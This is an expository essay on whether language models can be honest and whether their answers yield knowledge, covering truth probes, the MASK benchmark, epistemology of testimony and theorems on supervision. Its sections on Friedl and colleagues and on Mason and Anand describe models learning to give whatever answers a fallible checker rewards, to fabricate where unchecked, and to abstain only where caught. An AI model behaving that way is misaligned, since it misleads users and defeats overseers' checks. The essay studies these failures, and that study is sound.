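| Statement | True? | Common opinion? | Words often appear together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Riga is in Ecuador | No | No | No |
| Riga is not in Latvia | No | No | Yes |
| The colour red makes bulls angry | No | Yes | Yes |

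A probe trained on statements like the first two could have learned any of the three properties. A tester can use negated statements to detect a probe that relies on associated words. To separate truth from common opinion, the tester needs popular misconceptions that the tester doesn't share, and lists of cities and medicines probably contain few of them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out a further problem with the labels. People label statements by what they know, but the probe is supposed to recover what the model has learned. If a model has learned, falsely, that Bissau is in Congo, a probe that perfectly recovered its beliefs would label that statement true, and the tester would mark this as an error. If a probe matches the human labels 95% of the time, the other 5% could be the probe's mistakes or the model's false beliefs. The "neither" category covers facts the model never learned,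 but not those it learned wrongly.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it writes an answer. Changing the representations tests this better. Ren and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differed between prompts for honest and dishonest answers, then trained it to shift towards the honest pattern. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the smaller Llama 2 model they tested and 13.1% for the larger one, so the pattern affects behaviour. But a plain instruction to be honest raised the same scores by 12.2% and 8.8% respectively, and the pattern may represent compliance with such an instruction rather than a belief about any particular fact.

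### When rewarding true answers produces honest ones

Developers might hope to make a model honest by rewarding true answers, without having to read its beliefs. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues published a formal analysis of when this works. They study "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to report what it knows about things its questioners cannot observe.

They model the world as a network of variables that affect one another, and give the AI system, or agent, its own and possibly mistaken version of that network. For a question about a variable Y, such as the year the bridge opened:

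- The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y.
- The answer y is honest if and only if Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

Pr_A is the probability under the agent's own model of the world, and o is what the agent observes. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. If the agent gives 1932 a 60% probability, 1923 a 30% probability and all other years 10% between them, the only honest answer is "1932".

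Now suppose a perfect checker awards 1 point for a true answer and 0 for a false one. By the agent's own estimate, the expected reward is 0.6 for "1932" and 0.3 for "1923". Its best guess always has the highest expected reward, so the reward favours honesty even when the guess is wrong.

An agent's honest answers are the same as its truthful answers when its observations are enough to identify the right answer and it is capable enough to use them. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that an agent able to perform optimally under every change to its environment must have learned how that environment works. As an agent with sufficient observations improves, the probability it assigns to the right answer eventually passes 50%, and its best guess is then correct.

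Honesty can still score best when the checker makes mistakes, if those mistakes are random. A checker that marks 10% of answers wrongly at random gives a true answer an average of 0.9 points and a false one 0.1. But if the checker has the wrong date for the bridge's opening and always marks "1923" as correct, that answer gets the point every time. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a checker makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict during training, every fully capable agent will be dishonest. Such an agent, which they call an "evaluation simulator", will give the answers that the checker marks as true.

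Their main theorem covers a checker that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. They give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. If she labels 1,000 simple pieces, all correctly, then an honest agent, which reports its own view, and a simulator, which predicts her label, both score 1,000. They differ only on code with a fault too subtle for her to see, where the honest agent answers "faulty" and the simulator answers "correct". A training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well may produce either.

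Adding the subtle faults to the training set doesn't help if the same engineer labels them, because her mistakes would become part of the training. If those mistakes were predictable, the simulator would score higher than the honest agent. Developers need a better checker, or a way to observe what was hidden. For example, astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever become observable.

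The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. Real training methods probably find some solutions more easily than others. They might favour honesty if reporting one's own view is simpler than predicting someone else's, or simulation if the training text is full of human opinions. Perfect scores in training can't show which has happened. The theorem wouldn't apply if a developer could reward a model for its internal state, but that would require a probe that tracks the model's beliefs.

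Several assumptions limit the result further. The proof assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover an AI system with concepts that people lack. It also assumes that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The theorems on capable agents assume that an answer affects nothing but the reward, which is doubtful for a system whose advice people follow. No existing model performs optimally under every possible change.

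The definition of honesty is also narrow, because it doesn't cover degrees of confidence or the answer "I don't know". Under this definition, an agent that gives 1932 a probability of 30%, and every other year less, is honest if it answers "1932" without qualification. DeVilling's objection to models that state guesses as facts would apply to that answer.

### Whether models have beliefs

Asking whether a model says what it believes assumes that it has beliefs, which many people would deny. On their view, a model produces probable text and can no more lie than a parrot can. Critics who call AI output bullshit also deny that models care about the truth.

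Ren and colleagues accept that the question is open, but MASK uses an operational definition of belief. A model believes an answer if it gives that answer consistently when asked neutrally and the answer fits its responses to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also send a traveller bound for the French capital to Paris. Ren and colleagues also cite research on internal representations, such as the finding that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello keeps a representation of the board.

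Friedl and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what beliefs are. Representationalists look for internal states that stand for facts, while dispositionalists look at patterns of behaviour. MASK's definition fits the dispositionalist view better, and probes are closer to the representationalist one. Friedl and colleagues treat an agent's beliefs as its model of the world, without claiming that it has a mind or is conscious.

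The reply is enough for much of what MASK measures. Someone who rejects the word "belief" can replace it with "stable neutral answer". If a model gives the poverty rate as 11.4% when asked plainly but as under 5% in a press statement, people have reason to distrust the press statement, whatever is going on inside the model.

But the operational definition can't show that the neutral answer is what the model "really" thinks, because training shapes replies to neutral questions too. If training led a model into what Evans and colleagues called strategic delusion, it would deny a fact in every context, and MASK would score it as inaccurate but honest. A model that only predicts what its users would accept could also score as honest. For the "situation-provided facts" in MASK, about 27% of the private examples, testers treat the facts in the system prompt as the model's beliefs instead of eliciting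 its beliefs, so these examples test whether the model contradicts what it has just read.

The definition is also of little use when a model has no stable answer. Suppose a model gives three different figures for a statistic in response to neutral questions, then confidently invents a fourth under pressure. MASK records no belief and therefore no lie. Most people would still call a person dishonest for making up a figure this way, because the person would know they didn't have the answer.

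## Whether a high rate of true statements is enough for knowledge

People who ask a chatbot a question usually want to know the answer, and knowing seems to take more than believing something that happens to be true. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly, and a user believes the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 only because the chatbot said so. Philosophers disagree about whether this user knows the date, and much of the disagreement comes from a puzzle about lotteries.

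A woman holds a ticket in a lottery with 14 million possible combinations. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't seen the result. She reasons that her chance of winning was tiny and concludes, correctly, that she lost. Most people would say that she doesn't know she lost until she reads the next day's newspaper and sees that the winning numbers aren't hers.

Probability alone doesn't explain the difference. Suppose the newspaper misprints the winning numbers in one draw out of 100,000. A reader's belief about the winning numbers is then 140 times as likely to be wrong as the ticket holder's belief that she lost, but people still say the reader knows which numbers won.

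In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) gives another example. Suppose someone tears up your lottery ticket without looking at the results, simply because the odds were against it. Pritchard thinks you would be appalled and would say that this person didn't know the ticket had lost. The reaction is real, but it may have another cause. Tearing up a ticket gains nothing and risks a fortune, so it would be foolish even if knowledge were irrelevant.

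### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

In the 1970s Alvin Goldman developed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good eyesight is such a process and wishful thinking is not. On this view, a high rate of true statements counts in the chatbot's favour. But expecting a lottery ticket to lose is more reliable than almost any other process. If a true belief from a reliable process were always knowledge, the ticket holder would know that she lost without seeing the result.

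Goldman himself argued in 1976 that knowing something by looking also requires being able to rule out the relevant alternatives. His example is a driver who sees a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. The driver's eyesight is fine, but he would have mistaken a fake for a real barn, so he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

A reliabilist also has to specify which process to measure. "Asking this chatbot" might give true answers 99% of the time, and "asking this chatbot for the birthdays of little-known people" only 10%. An answer about such a birthday comes from both processes, so its reliability depends on which one is measured. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects anyone who quotes a truth rate as a reason to believe a particular answer.

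Robert Nozick proposed a different test in 1981, now called sensitivity. Roughly, a person knows something only if she would not have believed it, using the same method, had it been false. The ticket holder fails this test because she would have reasoned the same way if her ticket had won. If the newspaper reader's ticket had won, the paper would have printed her numbers, so she passes.

However, sensitivity seems to rule out too much. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in a block of flats and believes it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had caught on something, they would still have believed this. Yet most people would say that someone who uses a good chute every day knows where the rubbish goes.

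Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Pritchard have each defended modal safety instead. A belief is safe if, given how the person formed it, it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is not false in situations only slightly different from the actual one. The belief about the bag is safe if the chute is wide and smooth. The ticket holder's belief is not safe, because she would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Pritchard says that the newspaper reader's belief is safe, because respected newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

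The word "easily" is difficult to define. One wrong digit in a newspaper also looks like a small change. Pritchard can answer that several people would have to miss the misprint, so the error is more remote than it looks. But defenders of safety then need a way to judge remoteness without first deciding who has knowledge.

### Statistical evidence and a chatbot's random draw

Courts face a similar puzzle. Suppose a taxi injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Red company runs 90% of the taxis in town. Few people think a court should make the company pay. If Red and its rival Green ran the same number of taxis, many would accept the word of an eyewitness who said the taxi was red, even if such witnesses were right only 80% of the time.

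Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the witness offers individualised evidence, because the colour of the taxi caused the witness to say "red". Red's share of the market has no such connection with this accident. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) explained the difference through sensitivity. If a Green taxi had caused the injury, the witness would probably have said "green", but Red's market share would have been the same. They thought courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not because knowledge matters in itself. If a company has to pay for every unexplained accident because of its size, it gains little by driving more carefully.

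Martin Smith holds that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's being false, despite the evidence, would take more explaining than its being true. If the witness is wrong, there should be some reason, such as bad light or a lie. If the taxi turns out to be one of the 10% that Red doesn't own, there is nothing to explain. Similarly, a misprint calls for an explanation, but a winning ticket doesn't.

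A chatbot's published truth rate is like the market share. A score of 99% on a test is the same whether today's answer is true or false. But the user also has the answer itself, which may depend on the facts, as the witness's words do.

Chatbots also contain something close to a real lottery, because they normally draw their replies at random from the output distribution. Suppose a model learned the bridge's date from many correct texts, and puts 99% of its probability on 1932 and 1% on 1923. The user receives "1932". The theories agree about the newspaper reader but not about this user:

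| Requirement | Ticket holder | Newspaper reader | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method that is usually right (simple reliabilism) | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| A causal connection with the fact (Thomson) | Fails | Meets it | Meets it, through the texts |
| No such belief if it were false (Nozick) | Fails | Meets it | Very probably meets it |
| No error that could easily have happened (safety) | Fails | Meets it | Fails, because another draw could have given 1923 |
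| No error without a special explanation (Smith) | Fails | Meets it | Fails, because an unlucky draw needs none |

The user does well on sensitivity because, if the bridge had opened in a different year, the texts would have given that year and the model would almost certainly have repeated it. The ticket holder's reasoning has no similar connection to the draw. So the lottery puzzle doesn't by itself show that people can't learn facts from a chatbot.

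Whether the user's belief is safe also depends on how safety is defined. Under some versions, a belief is safe if that same belief could not easily have been false. The belief "the bridge opened in 1932" passes, since a different random draw wouldn't have changed when the bridge opened. Under Pritchard's version, the user's way of forming the belief must be one that could not easily have produced a false belief. Greedy decoding would remove the random draw, but a slightly different question might still produce a different answer.

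### Pritchard's argument against relying on AI

Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, applies the idea of safety to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. His argument has three premises:

1. A source can give mostly true information and still be one that could easily say something false.
2. Nobody should rely on a source that could easily say something false.
3. AI outputs are not responsive to the facts, so they could easily be false even though most are true.

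It follows that nobody should rely on AI outputs as information.

His main example for the first two premises is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has one especially weak part. That part could easily give way, and the whole parachute may then fail, so nobody should rely on the parachute. He also describes an alarm clock that works 99% of the time but sometimes doesn't go off, for no apparent reason. Someone with an important interview in the morning shouldn't rely on that clock.

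To support the third premise, Pritchard contrasts AI with human thought. People form beliefs in response to a physical and social world, whereas a model learns only from what people have written in response to that world, then predicts a suitable output. He treats hallucinations as the visible result of this difference. A chatbot can present something entirely made up as fact, then readily agree that it was false when the user objects.

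In the other paper, Pritchard adds that knowledge requires safety, so a belief based only on an AI system's output is not knowledge. He doesn't deny that people can gain knowledge with AI's help. A user who checks the answer has independent support for it, and the resulting belief can be safe.

### Whether AI output is bullshit

Other philosophers have reached a similar practical conclusion by calling AI output bullshit. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that shows no concern for the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves some other purpose, such as impressing people, whether or not it happens to be true.

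Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its designers built it to write convincing text rather than to represent the world. They leave more open whether it also produces the hard kind, which depends on whether it has intentions.

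Pritchard replies that ChatGPT can't be a bullshitter. Bullshitters have motives that matter more to them than the truth, and on his view a chatbot has no motives at all, so it isn't even indifferent to the truth. (In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* he had adopted another writer's phrase, "epistemic indifference".) He still accepts that the comparison is natural, because AI and bullshitters are both sources that could easily produce false statements.

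Much of this dispute is about what "indifference" means. If it means only a lack of concern for the truth, as it seems to in the definition of soft bullshit, a pocket calculator is indifferent too, but nobody would call "7 × 8 = 56" bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that engineers design calculators to give correct results. Their charge would then depend on what developers train a system to do, and developers now reward many models for correct answers as well as convincing ones. In *Output first*, Wyatt proposes judging the quality of the output rather than applying Frankfurt's approach here. That seems more useful to someone who has to decide whether to believe an answer.

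### Whether the argument also condemns human testimony

The first premise is right. Two chatbots could each get 99% of answers right in different ways. Chatbot A has a 1% chance of error on every question, while chatbot B always gets the same 99 out of every 100 questions right and the other one wrong. If the bridge question is among B's 99, B could not easily have given the wrong year, but A could have. Their truth rates are identical, so a truth rate doesn't show how easily a system would go wrong on a given question. For the same reason, a 1% error rate doesn't prove that any particular answer is unsafe.

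B's users can't tell which question B answers falsely, and whether their method is safe depends on how we describe it. "Asking B about the bridge" is safe, but if the method is "asking B whatever comes up", a small change in what they ask could lead to a false belief. The generality problem therefore affects safety as well as reliabilism.

The second premise is weaker. The parachute seems untrustworthy partly because failure is fatal, and a 1% chance of death on each jump is too high whatever causes it. Pritchard says parachutists carry a second parachute to make failure remote, not because the first has a low success rate. But the second parachute also makes failure less likely. If each fails independently on 1% of jumps, both fail on one jump in 10,000.

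A cleaner test would hold the probability fixed. Suppose every parachute in one store has a weak part that fails once in a hundred jumps. In another store, 99 parachutes out of 100 are sound and one will never open. Someone who picks a parachute at random for a single jump has a 1% chance of parachute failure in either store. Most of the parachutes in the second store are safe in Pritchard's sense, but that gives this person no reason to prefer that store.

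The alarm clock example also suggests that the stakes matter. A clock that fails on 1% of mornings will fail three or four times a year. Many people would accept that on ordinary days but set a second alarm before an interview. Likewise, a chatbot that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for a pub quiz but not for giving the dose of a medicine.

The premise may also rule out a lot of human testimony as a source of knowledge. A tour guide who knows that work on the bridge began in 1923 and ended in 1932 could easily say one year when she means the other. Friends misremember birthdays and strangers give wrong directions, yet people still say they learned the way to the station from a stranger.

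Pritchard accepts that experts make mistakes and can deceive, but he thinks these errors differ from hallucinations. A mistaken expert is at least trying to give accurate information, and an honest person's statements are systematically connected with the truth. That probably makes honest people's errors rarer and easier to anticipate. But an honest person could still easily make a slip of the tongue, and safety depends on how easily an error could happen, not on what the speaker was trying to do.

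So the premise needs a standard for "easily". If the standard is strict enough to exclude the tired guide as a source of knowledge, people know much less from one another than they think. A standard that allows the guide may also allow a chatbot's answer about a well-documented bridge.

### Testing how easily a model errs

Testers can try to measure this by asking about the same fact in different words. They would write several versions of a question, ask each one several times, and calculate

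estimated error = false answers / all answers

Suppose testers ask a model when a bridge opened, wording the question 20 ways and asking each version five times, and four of the 100 answers are false. If the false answers are scattered across the wordings, any user might have received one. If all four came from "Did the bridge open in 1923 or in 1932?", the risk is mainly to people who ask that way. An average over many unrelated questions would hide this difference.

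Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues give an informal example from 2023 in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. In March they asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and it gave the dates 1802 and 1815, centuries after his death in 1519. In July it answered 1502, close to the usual date of about 1503. They suggest that it had learned from its mistakes, perhaps through users' feedback. Chance or a change of model could also explain the July answer, and ChatGPT's answers had already varied in March.

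If a model gives no false answers in 20 independent attempts on such a test, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). To lower that limit to 1%, testers would need about 300 answers in a row without an error. They also need an independent answer key, because a model can be consistently wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 was about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

Someone also has to decide which wordings are close enough to count. "When did the bridge open?" and "What year did it open?" are clearly close enough. A request for an article based on a false date is less similar, but it may produce far more errors, as such requests did in the study by Bashlovkina and colleagues. Whether those errors make a model's answers to neutral questions unsafe depends on how easily the user might have made the other request.

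Pritchard uses a similar test for images, in which pixel changes too small for people to see can make a system describe a picture wrongly. The study he cites tested image classifiers, which are simpler than current chatbots, so it doesn't show how easily today's models make such errors. Making small changes to the input is still a good way to test his claim. Rewording a question many times gives an estimate of how likely the system is to be right in nearby cases. This only approximates safety, but it does so much better than an overall truth rate.

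### Whether AI answers depend on the facts

The third premise seems too general even for a model without tools. Hardly anyone alive remembers the opening of the bridge, so people also learn the date from what others wrote. A chain of causes runs from the opening ceremony through newspapers and books to a reader or a model. People can know facts about an event through such indirect contact, so indirect contact alone can't prevent a model from knowing them.

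For some questions, however, the chain is missing. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday would presumably have been the same if he had been born on another day. For other questions, the chain leads back to what people commonly say, which may be false. Robin Hill wrote in Communications of the ACM that a chatbot's response shows people what many others say about a topic. That is a good guide to the year a famous bridge opened, but many people also say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

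Tools can connect an answer with the facts more directly, and the premise is false of steps that use them this way. If someone asks for the temperature in Sydney and the system reads it from a weather station, the answer will change with the weather. If the system sends 17 × 23 to a calculator, the result depends on arithmetic and not on what people have written about those numbers.

The model still has to choose what to send to the tool and report what comes back. Hicks, Humphries and Slater noted that connecting GPT-4 to Wolfram Alpha, a mathematics program, improved it only moderately, partly because it often failed to put problems in a form the program could use. Current models use tools much better, but they can still make the same kinds of error, as Google's mistake about Yo-Yo Ma shows. The answer about the invented hot-dog champion depended closely on a web page whose claims didn't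 depend on the facts.

Checking can reduce errors. If a system gives a false answer 1% of the time and a checker catches 90% of those, undetected false answers fall to 0.1% of all answers. The benefit depends on the checker not sharing the system's mistakes. For example, a second search for the hot-dog champion might have found the same blog post.

Pritchard limits his claim to the current wave of generative AI and leaves open whether later systems could be trustworthy. He doubts that agents, which carry out tasks with tools, will be any better, because developers usually build them on top of generative models. That doesn't follow from his own view of safety. A good calculator or an independent check could make an answer safer without improving the underlying model, just as a second parachute makes a jump safer without improving the first.

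His evidence from retractions is also mixed. He thinks that a confused or deceitful source would defend its error, so a chatbot that readily gives way shows that it is disconnected from the truth. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater cite research in which a model did nearly the opposite. When asked to justify a false claim, it rarely corrected itself and confidently added more falsehoods. Either behaviour is a good reason for caution, but neither measures how often an ordinary answer would be different if the facts were different.

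### Whether knowledge needs someone to vouch for a claim

Most of what people know comes from testimony, which in philosophy means any case of one person telling another something. The disagreement about AI is partly over whether testimony must come from a person. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that the standard theories require a testifier to intend to tell people something, to be open to praise or blame for what they say, and to be the kind of thing that others can trust and that can betray them. On the usual view, chatbots meet none of these requirements.

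Some of the examples suggest that listeners don't need such a speaker. Elizabeth Fricker calls automatic announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she accepts that passengers who learn that a machine produced the voice still have good grounds for believing it. Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job, and argues that pupils can gain knowledge from a teacher who doesn't believe what she tells them. Pritchard agrees that the pupils should rely on the information, but says that they would feel betrayed if they found out. Even if they did, they would still remember the biology they had learned.

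Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". In his definition, a person S obtains knowledge that p from a chatbot in this way if:

- the chatbot's output states p or lets S infer it;
- an AI system generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved;
- S experiences the output much as S would experience being told p by a person;
- p is true.

His examples include a virtual assistant that checks a World Health Organization dashboard for the number of Covid-19 vaccine doses given so far and reports it in a sentence that nobody wrote in advance. A recorded message from a defibrillator doesn't count, because a person composed it.

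The definition shows how to extend the word "testimony" to chatbots without claiming that they have intentions, but it is too weak as a set of conditions for knowledge. If a chatbot guesses someone's birthday and happens to be right, a user who believes it meets all four conditions but doesn't know the birthday. Freiman needs to add a condition about reliability, safety or justification, which brings back the questions that the lottery raised.

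He also traces responsibility for AI-testimony back to the people and institutions behind the system, though he admits that it is hard to divide among so many. This approach works better for the vaccine assistant than for a general chatbot. Someone can check the dashboard and the program that reads it, but nobody at an AI company has considered most of its chatbot's answers.

Heersmink and colleagues call this a gap in responsibility, a term they take from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod. When people rely on an ordinary instrument, some expert usually understands it well enough to assure them that it works. No expert could give such a general assurance for ChatGPT or for Bard, the Google chatbot the paper also examines, although a historian can confirm one date and an engineer can say roughly when errors are likely.

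Users still have some evidence to go on. Heersmink and colleagues start from Goldman's work on how people without training can choose between experts. A layperson can consider how well an expert argues, whether other experts agree, how they rate the expert, the expert's past record, and any interests or biases. In 2023 users could apply few of these tests to chatbots, because the companies disclosed so little about the training data. Public benchmarks now give users more of a record to check, although an average score may not show how reliable a chatbot is on a particular question.

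The style of the answers is a separate problem. Some philosophers hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Tyler Burge defends this view on the grounds that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source. Others require positive reasons, which may include a speaker's confidence and consistency. A chatbot can be fluent and confident when it is wrong, so Heersmink and colleagues warn that its output may win trust by looking like testimony. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, compares chatbots with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge to how people decide what to believe.

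Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that a model can pass on information reliably but denies that this is enough for knowledge. He distinguishes this from reflective knowledge, in which people understand why a claim is true. If they can't understand why, they should at least keep assessing how reliable their sources are. On his account, models pass on information that people have already justified, and only reflective justification produces knowledge. He fears that people who can easily get correct results from models will stop trying to understand them.

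The fear is reasonable, but understanding is a demanding standard for everyday knowledge. Someone who reads the bridge's date in an encyclopedia usually can't explain how historians established it, but most people would still say they know it. Hila's fallback, assessing the source, fits such cases better. Chatbot users can also apply it by learning which kinds of question a system handles well.

The station announcement and the creationist teacher suggest that knowledge doesn't require a speaker who believes the claim. It seems to require a channel that is reliable for the kind of question being asked, and probably one whose errors aren't a matter of luck. People who can vouch for the channel help because they have tested it and will repair it when it fails.

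### What a citation adds

Heersmink and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, that chatbots point to their source material whenever they present something as true. When they asked who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, both chatbots correctly named Marie Curie, but only Bard linked to a page, Wikipedia's list of female laureates. A reader who opens such a page and finds the name no longer has to take the chatbot's word for it. Whether the reader gains knowledge then depends mostly on the page. Pritchard's argument does not rule out knowledge here, because the reader has independent support.

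It is less clear what a link adds if nobody opens it. A museum vouches for its own page, but not for a chatbot's summary of it. The reader benefits from the museum's authority only if the summary is accurate, so a reader who doesn't open the link is still relying on the chatbot, now for a claim about the museum's page as well as one about the bridge. In the PwC test of research reports, the cited pages supported too small a share of the claims to satisfy even a simple reliabilist.

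An unopened link can still be evidence if false answers get good-looking links less often than true ones. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are true, and it adds a link to a respectable site to 90% of its true answers and 80% of its false ones. The probability that an answer with such a link is true is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 91%

The link raises the probability by only one percentage point. If the chatbot gave such links to 10% of its false answers, the probability would be about 99%. The link looks equally authoritative in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which kind of chatbot they are using.

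In 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Bard for a short essay with references on a subject the researchers knew well. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent journal article, and Bard cited a nonexistent book. The invented authors had names similar to those of real researchers in the field. An expert would probably notice the fabrication, but a newcomer might think the references were real.

A reader could expose those references by searching for them. That quick check finds fewer of the errors now that most links lead to real, relevant pages. A link therefore mainly helps readers who compare the claim with the page, even if the system attached the link after writing the answer.

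## Whether one system can be maximal on every layer

Zhavoronkov and colleagues want developers to combine work on internal representations, retrieval, attribution, verification and calibration in a single design. They don't discuss whether these goals could conflict. But a system that maximises one property and ignores the rest is a poor one:

| Property maximised alone | A system that achieves it | What goes wrong |
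|---|---|---|
| Absence of false statements | It never answers | Nobody learns anything |
| Coverage | It answers everything and guesses where it has to | It invents birthdays and references |
| Source support | It only quotes pages, with a link to each | It repeats the page that dates the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1923 |
| Honesty | It says whatever it believes | It reports its own errors sincerely |

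The definitions don't make these goals contradictory. A system would score perfectly on all of them if it knew every answer, said what it believed and had a sound document to support each claim. In practice, some truths aren't in any document, so a system has to leave questions about them unanswered or answer without support.

Documents can also be wrong. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the only page a chatbot can find says 1923, but the chatbot learned the correct year, 1932, in training. If it answers "1932", the answer is true and honest but unsupported. The page supports "1923", but that answer is false and the chatbot doesn't believe it. "This page gives 1923" is true, honest and supported, but it doesn't answer the question. The most useful reply probably gives both years and explains that only 1923 comes from the page, which still leaves 1932 without a source.

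### A question about a study that may not exist

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that some of these limits are unavoidable. They imagine someone asking what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The right response is to report the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and to abstain in world B, where neither the study nor the researcher exists.

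They represent a model as a policy π, which gives each possible reply a probability that depends only on the question q. For a small margin of error ε, they call the policy "epistemically honest" if:

- π(correct answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε when the question has an answer;
- π(abstention | q) ≥ 1 − ε when it has none.

The policy sees only the question, so its probabilities are the same in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to give the correct answer and the abstention a combined probability of at least 2(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, that is 90% + 90% = 180%. The total exceeds 100% whenever ε is below 0.5, so no policy can then be honest in both worlds.

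The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the definitions. "Honesty" here means agreement with the world rather than with the model's beliefs, so it combines truth with well-judged abstention. A human expert with no way to look anything up would also fail this test. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, a model that believes the study exists is honest when it answers, even in world B.

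The proof also holds the model fixed while the world changes, but real models learn from text written in their own world. If Yamamoto published a study, the training text may mention it, in which case the model will differ from one trained in a world without the study. The theorem therefore matters most for facts that didn't affect the training text, such as a study that came out later.

The premise fails with retrieval, because search results can differ between the two worlds. Mason and Anand recognise this and offer a separate theorem for systems with retrieval. They also say that the original result still holds with retrieval if the system outputs only text. That doesn't follow, because the proof depends on the model's inputs rather than its outputs.

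### What a checker with a limited budget can teach

A system with the right documents could answer in world A and abstain in world B, so Mason and Anand ask whether training could teach it to do so. In their setting, a supervisor rewards replies but can do only a limited amount of checking on each one. If a check would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees only the question and the reply.

Suppose the supervisor has ten minutes to check an answer, but finding Yamamoto's paper would take an hour. The supervisor can't tell whether a plausible summary of the study is accurate, so the summary earns the same reward either way. That reward gives the system no reason to answer when its summary would be accurate and abstain when it would be inaccurate. Mason and Anand add that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to an abstention, which encourages fabrication.

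The assumption is very close to the conclusion, since a checker who can't see a difference can't teach it directly. Mason and Anand verified their proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, and they say the results depend on their definitions. For this theorem, Lean confirms only that identical observations produce identical training updates. The step from that to what the system finally learns is informal.

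That step is weak because a system learns from all its training questions together. Suppose the supervisor can check replies about a thousand well-indexed studies. The system might learn to answer when a retrieved document describes the study and abstain when none does, then apply the same rule to Yamamoto. It might instead learn to abstain only where the supervisor can catch it, like the simulators Friedl and colleagues describe. The theorem doesn't show which rule the system will learn.

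The limit also applies to each question separately. With an average of ten minutes per reply, a supervisor could spend an hour on one reply in six. If an unchecked answer earned 1 point and a fabrication that the supervisor caught lost k points, the expected reward for fabricating would be

5/6 − k/6

This is negative if k is greater than 5, so abstaining for 0 points would be better. Random checks with a large enough penalty could therefore discourage fabrication without raising the average cost. Mason and Anand also exclude supervision during training from their paper's scope, which is an odd restriction for a theorem about learning.

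Adding more judges doesn't help if each new judge sees only the previous judge's output. A judge who opens the original documents avoids this problem. A citation that links to the right passage might make this practical for the supervisor by cutting the check from an hour to a minute. But a supervisor who only compares the answer with the linked page would still reward "1923" if the page gives that year and is wrong.

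### Confidence that ran against accuracy

Mason and Anand also asked models how confident they were in their answers. Half of the 200 questions had known answers, and the other half had none, such as questions about invented people, fictional papers or future events. The models were small open ones from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so models tended to state more confidence where they should have stated less. Mason and Anand conclude that models are most confident when they are making things up.

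The scoring may explain part of this. The paper doesn't say how the researchers turned the models' replies into confidence scores. For the other measures, the appendix shows that they calculated AUROC from how well each measure separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right replies from wrong ones. If they did the same for stated confidence, a model that was correctly confident that a study didn't exist would count as overconfident.

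Such replies must have been common. The models responded correctly to 75.8% of all questions. Even if they got every answerable question right, they must have responded correctly to at least 51.6% of the unanswerable ones.

Mason and Anand recommend that companies publish the entropy of each token as an alternative to stated confidence. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mason and Anand tested how well different signals work for choosing which replies to check. The figures below for random choice are calculated assuming that a check corrects every error it finds.

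| How replies are chosen | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a separate check for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

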